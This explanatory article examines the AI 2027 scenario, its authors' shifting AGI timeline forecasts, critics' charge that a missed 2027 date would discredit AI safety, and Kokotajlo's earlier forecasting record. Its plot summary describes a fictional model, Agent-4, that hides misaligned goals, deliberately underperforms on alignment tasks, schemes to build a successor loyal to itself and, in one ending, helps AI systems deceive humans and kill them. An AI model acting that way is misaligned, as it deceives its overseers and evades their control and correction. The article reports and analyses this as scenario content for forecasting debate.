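# How the AI 2027 authors answer the charge that short-timeline warnings discredit AI safety

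## What did the AI 2027 authors publish, and what are they accused of?

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a detailed story about the near future of artificial intelligence, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far surpass human ability by the end of that year. In the ending the authors thought more likely, almost everyone is dead by the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published the story online on 3 April 2025 with several research supplements.

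AI 2027 drew praise and a large readership, but some critics, including people who are themselves worried about AI, objected to the date. They said that if 2027 passes without superhuman AI, the public will stop listening to people in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI.

### The authors

Kokotajlo leads the organisation. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, he worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI and called for more transparency from the top AI companies when he left. He was already known as a forecaster for a 2021 essay about the next five years of AI. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by RAND, an American research institute. Thomas Larsen founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard.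 Alexander is a well-known blogger.

In episode *50* of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland described in August 2026 who did what on AI 2027. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative. Larsen joined around mid-2024 and did a lot of the later drafting. Towards the end, Lifland concentrated on two of the supplements: the timelines forecast, about when AI will be able to automate coding, and the takeoff forecast, about how fast things move after that. Dean, working part-time, handled computing power and security.

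Alexander spent much less time on the project than the other four, but he rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks this contributed a great deal to the project's success. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said he could take no credit for the forecast itself.

### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors' working version is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all such tasks. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Lifland told AXRP that "much better" roughly means the gap between the AI and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the median one.

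The story moves from one of these to the next through an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that follows when AI does AI research, because better AI does faster research, which produces better AI. AI 2027 tracks this with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which is progress from better training methods rather than more chips. At a multiplier of 1.5, which the fictional leading company reaches in early 2026, a week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it.

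| Milestone in the story | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job on AI research tasks, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The same, for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
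| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The authors have since changed some of their definitions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. Its Automated Coder (AC) is AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The SAR is now defined similarly, as AI that a company would prefer, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Comparing forecasts from 2025 and 2026 therefore requires some care, because "automated coding" does not mean quite the same thing in both.

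### The plot

Through 2025 and 2026 the story stays fairly close to the present. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, are impressive but unreliable. Coding agents become useful first. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds the world's largest datacentres and focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. China, short of advanced chips, begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026.

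In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, and keeps it in-house. The next month Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that China can run a copy. China had been well behind, but after the theft the Americans make every decision with a rival close behind them.

By March a successor, Agent-3, has automated coding. By September each copy of the next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed. Even so, algorithmic progress is only about fifty times faster, because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments.

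Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has left it with goals its makers didn't intend. It hides this, and plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. The safety researchers find suggestive but inconclusive evidence. For example, when they add random noise to the model, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been spending effort on doing them badly. A whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. The story forks when a committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China two months behind.

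In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. Companies, the government and the military adopt Agent-5 because its advice is excellent and because China is doing the same with its own AI. During 2028 and 2029, the AIs direct an industrial build-up in which robots build factories that build more robots. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, arrange a treaty that looks to the humans like peace. In mid-2030, when AI no longer needs people to keep its industry running, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. The plot also includes a version of the worry that critics raise about AI 2027 itself. In a passage set in 2028, the AI safety community has become a laughing stock because it predicted one disaster after another and none of them came.

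In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes six to four the other way. OpenBrain cuts the communication between copies of Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, catches the model lying and shuts it down. The company returns to less capable models that reason in readable English and builds on them to create a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. The United States makes a deal with China's AI, which is still misaligned, and prosperity follows, though a small committee holds an alarming amount of power.

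This branch is not the authors' plan. Lifland told AXRP that humanity barely gets by in it. He and his colleagues tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the alignment problem in a pause of two or three months, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic. They kept the second ending partly to show what success would require, and partly because they feared that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. Their recommendation came later, in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a course in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040.

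### Why they wrote a story

Kokotajlo and colleagues state in the foreword that their goal is "predictive accuracy." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and hardly anyone had described a plausible path through such a period. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in the PDF edition that they don't want to hype AI and that much of the scenario is guesswork.

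They also wanted to give opponents specific claims to dispute. Claims about the future are often too vague to be wrong, but readers of a dated story can point to the month when it stops being believable. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, recall putting a lot of effort into filling the text with falsifiable predictions. The organisation offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It also took bets, including one in which Diego Basch staked $100 that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028.

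The remaining motive was to reach a wide audience. Lifland said that a scenario feels more pressing and real to such an audience than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish reading it.

This last aim conflicts with the first, because every added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true as written. Lifland acknowledged the trade-off. He said the authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions (the timeline, misalignment and the role of governments), but had to pick among possibilities for the finer details. He recalled that the particular goals they gave the AI, for instance, had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

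Choosing the most likely event at every step does not produce a likely story. Lifland's example was a 3% chance each month of something very strange. A writer who picks the most likely event each month will always leave it out, yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. He thought in hindsight that the scenario probably had too few strange events, though he granted that each one would have given critics more to attack.

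The authors' confidence also drops sharply partway through the scenario. The AI Futures Project runs a four-hour role-playing exercise based on it, starting in April 2027 of the story, which the project says is the last point that feels to its staff anywhere close to a robust prediction. Everything that made the scenario famous, including the rogue AI and the two endings, comes later.

### How the forecasts relate to the story

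The AI 2027 website has a narrative with charts beside it and technical supplements behind it. The authors wrote the story and the research in parallel over many months, revising both, although a visitor could easily assume that they built a model, ran it and then wrote up the result. The connection between the story and the research varies from one supplement to another.

Dean's estimates of computing power came early and went into the text more or less directly. The forecast of AI goals began as a list of hypotheses, and the authors chose the one they found most plausible. The timelines and takeoff forecasts mostly came later. Lifland told AXRP that by then, moving the events to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. The takeoff work informed the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the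 two forecasts served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

The year was based on Kokotajlo's judgement when the project began. He thought AI was already strong at most things except long tasks, which require it to plan, notice its own mistakes and change course. He also thought a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough.

A fault in the timelines model does not by itself refute the scenario, because the scenario did not come from the model. For the same reason, the model supports the scenario less than its place on the website suggests. It shows that 2027 was compatible with one explicit set of assumptions, chosen by people who already found 2027 plausible.

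### The readership

Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* round-up of media and reactions, and 166,000 watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and on Glenn Beck's show, which reach very different audiences. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, had recommended the scenario in a comment that the authors printed on the site, noting that nobody has a crystal ball.

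Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about his 90th percentile, meaning he had thought there was roughly a one-in-ten chance of a larger one. He said most of the attention was positive, and some of it came from people who thought the scenario was wrong but worth reading. He was disappointed that so few good alternative scenarios followed. He also conceded that the title had helped fix attention on the date more than the team had anticipated. Many readers moved towards thinking that AGI could come soon, which he considers the right direction, while others fixated on 2027 exactly.

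### The charge

The scenario's main date is the year in its title, which has not begun as of December 2026. Critics charge that a warning tied to a near date will make AI safety less credible if the date passes without the predicted event. In practice, they combine three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

Critics say that the authors did not expect 2027 themselves. This accusation is about candour, so it should be judged by comparing what each author believed with what they said in public at the time. The authors' reply starts from the fact that 2027 was their modal year, the single year they thought most likely. They could hold that view and still expect a later date on balance.

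Critics say the forecasts do not deserve the trust the authors asked for. The authors offered their past predictions and technical supplements as reasons to take the scenario seriously, and critics find fault with both. Honesty does not answer this criticism, because a forecaster can sincerely report a belief and still have poor grounds for it.

Critics also say that a missed date will damage everyone who warns about AI, including people who never named a year. This is a forecast of how the public and politicians will react, and it could come true even if the authors were candid and their methods were sound. Even when someone correctly gives an event a 40% chance, it will probably not happen.

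## What dates did the authors believe, and when?

Much of the dispute over 2027 comes from confusing two ways of summing up a forecast in one date. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The figures below are invented and are not any author's forecast, but they show how far apart the two can be.

| Year (invented example) | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Running total |
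|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 12% | 15% |
| 2027 | 20% | 35% |
| 2028 | 15% | 50% |
| 2029 | 10% | 60% |
| 2030 | 8% | 68% |
| Later or never | 32% | 100% |

The mode here is 2027, because no other year has a chance as high as 20%. The median is the end of 2028, when the running total reaches 50%. This forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 65% chance that AGI comes later or never.

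The authors attribute the gap to shocks that could delay AI. A writer who picks the most likely course will leave these shocks out, as with Lifland's strange events. Yet if three independent shocks each have a 30% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A story without delays therefore reaches AGI earlier than its writer expects on balance.

### The choice of 2027

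The story's date was originally Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, which had been 2027 since December 2022 and was still 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024. For that forecast, he relied on his view about training on long tasks and on a crude early version of the "benchmarks and gaps" model, which estimates when AI will master a set of research engineering tests, then adds time for the gaps between those tests and real work.

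In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo announced that his median had moved to 2028. He said the main reason was the benchmarks and gaps argument, which Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. But he suspected that it convinced him because his intuitions had already been shaped by events such as a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

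The team considered moving the story back a year but decided against it, partly to avoid the rewriting and partly because, as Kokotajlo recalled, the implications would have been much the same. He said they would have rewritten it if they had concluded from the modelling that 2027 was implausible. They recorded the change in timelines in the scenario's first footnote. Kokotajlo also mentioned it on social media and in an interview with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, and he did not expect people to make much of it.

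In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and "because it would be annoying to change." Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as an 80th percentile case for speed, meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving that fast or faster. Lifland has since described it in the same terms.

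Lifland, the timelines model's main author, had a median of 2031 for AGI at publication. The two versions of the model on the website gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. His personal median for that milestone was 2030, two to three years later, because he thought the model might be mistaken or might leave something out. He then added a year to get from the superhuman coder to AGI.

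The title "AI 2027" came from an internal survey. Kokotajlo ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. His first choice echoed his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which he had published unfinished. Team discussion had also persuaded him that the title should be short and include the number 27. In hindsight he thinks only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027". The survey listed that option with the web address superintelligence2027.com, so it also came with the year.

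### Whether readers could tell

Taylor Lunt, who wrote a long critique of the scenario, argued with Lifland online about its presentation. Lunt thought it had enough disclaimers but that its form contradicted them. To Lunt, the citations, footnotes, statistics, typography and 193 pages of supporting research made it look like serious academic work with firm conclusions, and the detailed story made the authors sound even more confident. Lunt would have preferred a front page that described the work as a best guess, made by using mathematics to combine arbitrary intuitions.

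Lifland accepted much of this criticism. He agreed that the forecasts involved a lot of guesswork and said the summaries of the timelines and takeoff forecasts should have carried a stronger disclaimer. He also thought the team probably should have made its uncertainty about the date clearer at launch, or taken the time to push the story back after Kokotajlo's median changed. But he objected to the word "arbitrary", saying the authors had spent more time on these questions than almost anyone. He said they had tried to convey that the work was both among the best available and highly uncertain, and conceded that they might have misjudged the balance.

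In the same exchange, Lunt called 2027 "an insane median estimate", although none of the authors held it as a median when they published. Lifland replied that his median had never been as early as 2027. Lunt's misreading is itself evidence for Lunt's point. The website's wording may have contributed to it. In a box on uncertainty, Kokotajlo and colleagues described AI's climb during 2027, from research engineer to better than all humans at everything, as "roughly our median guess". They added that it could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster, which suggests that they meant the speed of the climb, but a reader could easily have applied "median" to the year.

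The authors did not conceal that their medians were later than 2027. Kokotajlo announced his before publication, and Alexander discussed the medians on launch day. But people who knew only the website had to open a footnote to learn about them, and most of those people had come to a page with "2027" at the top.

On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, the authors added a note to the foreword. They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". That phrase describes Kokotajlo's median of 2028 better than Lifland's median of 2031.

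### The record of revisions

The AI Futures Project later published a history of both men's AGI medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table below combines that history with the team's updates from 2026. Dates are medians unless a cell gives a probability. Figures are comparable only within a column, because AGI, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are different milestones.

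| Date of forecast | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo | Automated Coder: Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 | – | – | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | – | – | – |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 | – | – | – |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | – | – | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – | – | – | – |
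| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – | – |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| 10 November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all authors) | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all authors) | – | – | Likely in 2027 (all authors) |

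Some of the early AGI entries are approximate. Lifland's 2021 figure, for example, was for "transformative AI", a looser idea. The AGI entries for April 2026 are the authors' January dates moved a year and a half earlier, the change they reported.

From 2021 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. Lifland's moved almost three decades earlier before AI 2027 came out. He initially thought that people who work on AI safety were self-selected and biased towards short timelines. Then AI did much better than he had predicted on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and progress around GPT-4 was also faster than he expected. In mid-2024 he moved his median to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, a weaker reason than a test result. In December 2024 he moved it to 2032, after early versions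 of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected.

### Later during 2025

After publication, both men moved their dates later. In July 2025 Lifland went from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the timelines model and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down ("downlift"). By November he had moved to 2035, after seeing intermediate results from the AI Futures Model, a new model of timelines and takeoff that the team released at the end of the year.

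Kokotajlo moved his estimate to the end of 2029 in August, around the time of a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose views on timelines he broadly shared. In November he said events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". By January 2026 his estimate was December 2030.

In January Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the new model's, and his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model overestimated the time between the two milestones because it left out AI's effect on chip research and on the wider economy.

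### The January 2026 press reports

Newspapers covered the new model in January 2026, reporting that the authors were backing away from their prediction. The *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In its history of the forecasts, the AI Futures Project objected to this article and to others in the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*.

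Its main complaint was that reporters had compared an old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year, as the project assumes. Starting from 2027, his old mode, makes the delay look a year longer. Some articles also implied that the authors had once been confident of 2027. Others attributed the default dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, but they came from Lifland's settings. Although the website had labelled them correctly, the team changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings. It also wrote to each publication, but only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

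The reporters were right that the forecasts had moved later. Their main mistake was easy to make, as the project admitted in the same post: "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently."

### Earlier during 2026

By the time the correction appeared, the evidence was beginning to favor earlier dates. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues made their Automated Coder medians about a year and a half earlier, moving Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. They relied mostly on the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR had released a new version of the measure that showed a faster trend, and new models had kept to that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4,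 and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also changed his view of what an Automated Coder would need to do. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The new figure was his judgement of what that model's performance implied, since it could not be measured directly.

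Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method more than their dates in the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any does. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies.

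The simplest version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The present uplift was very uncertain. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4.

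All three methods gave similar dates, and the authors became somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo's overall median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Both forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible. The ranges remained wide, especially Lifland's. He gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

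### METR's report and the November forecast

The next revision was much larger. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

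The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

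Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated what the report implied for their own forecasts. They estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is close to 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74).

A speed-up of 1.7 applies to all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, so researchers themselves must be speeding up by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the report, worked through the case of a full doubling. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithmic progress has to go perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments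 is fixed, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which led Cotra to a rough figure of ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

Lifland and colleagues estimated that this put AI-driven acceleration of AI progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, they had judged that events overall were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

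The speed-up had been unlikely under their model. In August, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. Kokotajlo had also given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In the update, all the authors thought that milestone would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their working definition of AGI, before 2028.

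The authors reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to investigate) gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028. They also looked only at the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times. The median date in those was February 2027, or somewhat later if the speed-up also had to match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026. This last method deserves less weight because it relies on rare runs of a model that had just made a large error. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

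Other writers who took METR's findings seriously still thought the authors had moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not by much, and complained that people were reacting to a report whose conclusions they should have expected months earlier. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that more computing power for experiments had probably caused part of the acceleration.

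Tadepalli also separated the forecast's two milestones. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its evidence bears on when a Superhuman AI Researcher might arrive. Matching top experts in every other field may require data that AI companies can only collect slowly, a question METR did not examine. People who doubted that automated AI research would lead quickly to AGI had no new reason to change their minds. The authors' 35–65% therefore depends heavily on their existing view that the second milestone would soon follow the first.

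## Does their forecasting record earn them a hearing?

The authors' forecasts rest heavily on their own judgement, so their past accuracy matters. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed AI 2027. The main one is *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an essay describing each year from 2022 to 2026, posted more than a year before ChatGPT came out. When Alexander introduced AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote of Kokotajlo's essay, "He got it all right," and then listed some exceptions.

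### What Kokotajlo predicted in 2021

Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop on future scenarios. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly, and he admitted keeping some implausible passages because he couldn't think of anything better.

The table compares the essay's predictions with what happened. Many of the outcomes come from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview for the magazine *Asterisk* in which Clara Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo.

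| Year | Kokotajlo's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out in November |
| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers the cost within about a year | Training costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion |
| 2024 | No substantially bigger models; a US–China battle over chips; new factories ease the chip shortage; AI propaganda spreads | Some bigger models; chip controls had begun in 2022; the shortage got worse; propaganda had much less visible effect |
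| 2025 | Companies make models run longer before answering; AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | Models did run longer; AI had already played Diplomacy well in 2022 |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful; hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots; the internet splits into political territories | Assistants became useful; more than a billion people used chatbots; the split did not happen |

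The authors credit the essay with four main successes: chain-of-thought, inference scaling, chip export controls and $100 million training runs. The text supports some of these claims better than others. In chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps on the way to an answer. Kokotajlo predicted that models would write "notes-to-self" in 2024, but he expected this to work much less well than people hoped and often end in gibberish. In fact, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason this way, in September 2024.

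He did better on inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing time for each answer. His passage on 2025, in which companies stop competing on model size and run their models for longer, is close to what happened. He gave the export controls only one sentence, about a "full-on chip battle" with controls and tariffs. He told Collier that he had estimated training costs by extending trends from Ajeya Cotra's work.

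Alexander named two events that came earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI first beat humans at Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025. Kokotajlo was also wrong about why Diplomacy would matter. He had expected companies to build AI agents by training language models on games, but they mostly used mathematics, coding and web research problems.

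Alexander's third exception, propaganda, is a bigger failure than it sounds, because Kokotajlo's essay spends so much space on it. Kokotajlo predicted that by 2026 the internet would be divided among the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and AI. He told Collier that he was probably just wrong about this, although nobody has good data on how much AI affects political opinion.

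### How others have graded the essay

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) scored 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024 on correctness, from 0 to 2, and difficulty, from 1 (common knowledge) to 5 (no trend to go on). Nineteen were completely right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong, all of them at least fairly speculative. Spicer thought that Kokotajlo had done better on technology than on society and had somewhat underestimated what AI would be able to do.

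The predictions were less accurate for later years. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were completely right, compared with five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. Spicer calculated an average correctness of 1.43, compared with 0.82 for Isaac Asimov's predictions on the same scale. The comparison is not very fair, because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average.

Spicer spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and had to grade statements as vague as "The hype is building." Spicer also changed several scores after feedback from Lifland, who was about to publish AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Another grader could easily have reached a different total. For example, Spicer considered the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models one of the most impressive, but Collier pointed out that companies did train some bigger models that year.

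Spicer wrote too early to grade the 2026 chapter. Collier called its prediction about the arrival of AI assistants "very spot-on", and chatbots have more users than Kokotajlo predicted. He also correctly predicted a chip shortage in 2026, though he had expected an earlier shortage to end first.

Kokotajlo expected assistants to play video games with their users. General models can play some games to the end. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May and that Fable, a later Anthropic model, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June, in about 50 hours. But game-playing companions have not become an important product. Kokotajlo said he should have done more arithmetic on the business side, because processing a game's images is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

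Kokotajlo also predicted that chatbots that flatly denied having feelings would lose out commercially to more interesting ones. He considers this partly right. Companies have moved away from the standard denials, but Collier thought Anthropic and xAI had done so out of conviction, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

### From the essay to AI 2027

An early, public and specific forecast is valuable because nobody can adjust it afterwards. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who used hindsight against him to produce their own scenario from that year that was as detailed and more accurate. But people cite the essay because it did well, and if hundreds of forecasters had written similar ones, a few would have looked prescient by luck. Very few people did, so such luck probably explains only part of its success. Kokotajlo thinks he "kind of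 got lucky" with the exact years.

The essay also has only one author, and it stops just before the events people now argue about. Kokotajlo wrote in a later note that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027. He found that part difficult and confusing to write, so he published the rest first and never finished the draft. He worried that readers who expected AGI in twenty years or more had found the essay plausible without noticing where it was heading.

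The essay shows that Kokotajlo understood how companies would develop language models into chatbots and agents. This is a reason to take the 2025 and 2026 parts of AI 2027 seriously. It is much weaker evidence about how fast research goes once AI is doing it, or about whether AI would turn on its makers.

When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the essay should increase her trust in AI 2027, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead than the essay did, but it covers more technical change, including large organisations of AI agents, models that keep learning while in use, and the intelligence explosion. Spicer's scores are another reason for caution, because the essay scored worst in its third year, and 2027 is the third year of the new scenario.

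Collier was more sceptical of claims that differ greatly from anything in history. Kokotajlo replied that people often misjudge which claims those are. He argued that someone applying this rule two hundred years ago would have rejected most of what has happened since, and that the "sensible moderates" had repeatedly underestimated AI over the past decade. Collier, who counts herself among the moderates, agreed that they had. Their record is a good reason not to dismiss the scenario for sounding like science fiction, but it is not evidence for 2027 over 2032.

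### How AI 2027 has done so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the story. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on pace, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. As a rough example, company valuations in the story rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June, after two or three months. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is somewhere between a third and a half.

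Their overall figure was about 65%, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions, which gives more weight to categories with many entries, produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors considered this a worse indicator. In July 2026 they revised the overall figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

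The average hides large differences:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the authors had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was behind pace, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025.

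The last of these matters most for the rest of the story because it drives the intelligence explosion. At 65% of the story's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors adjusted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

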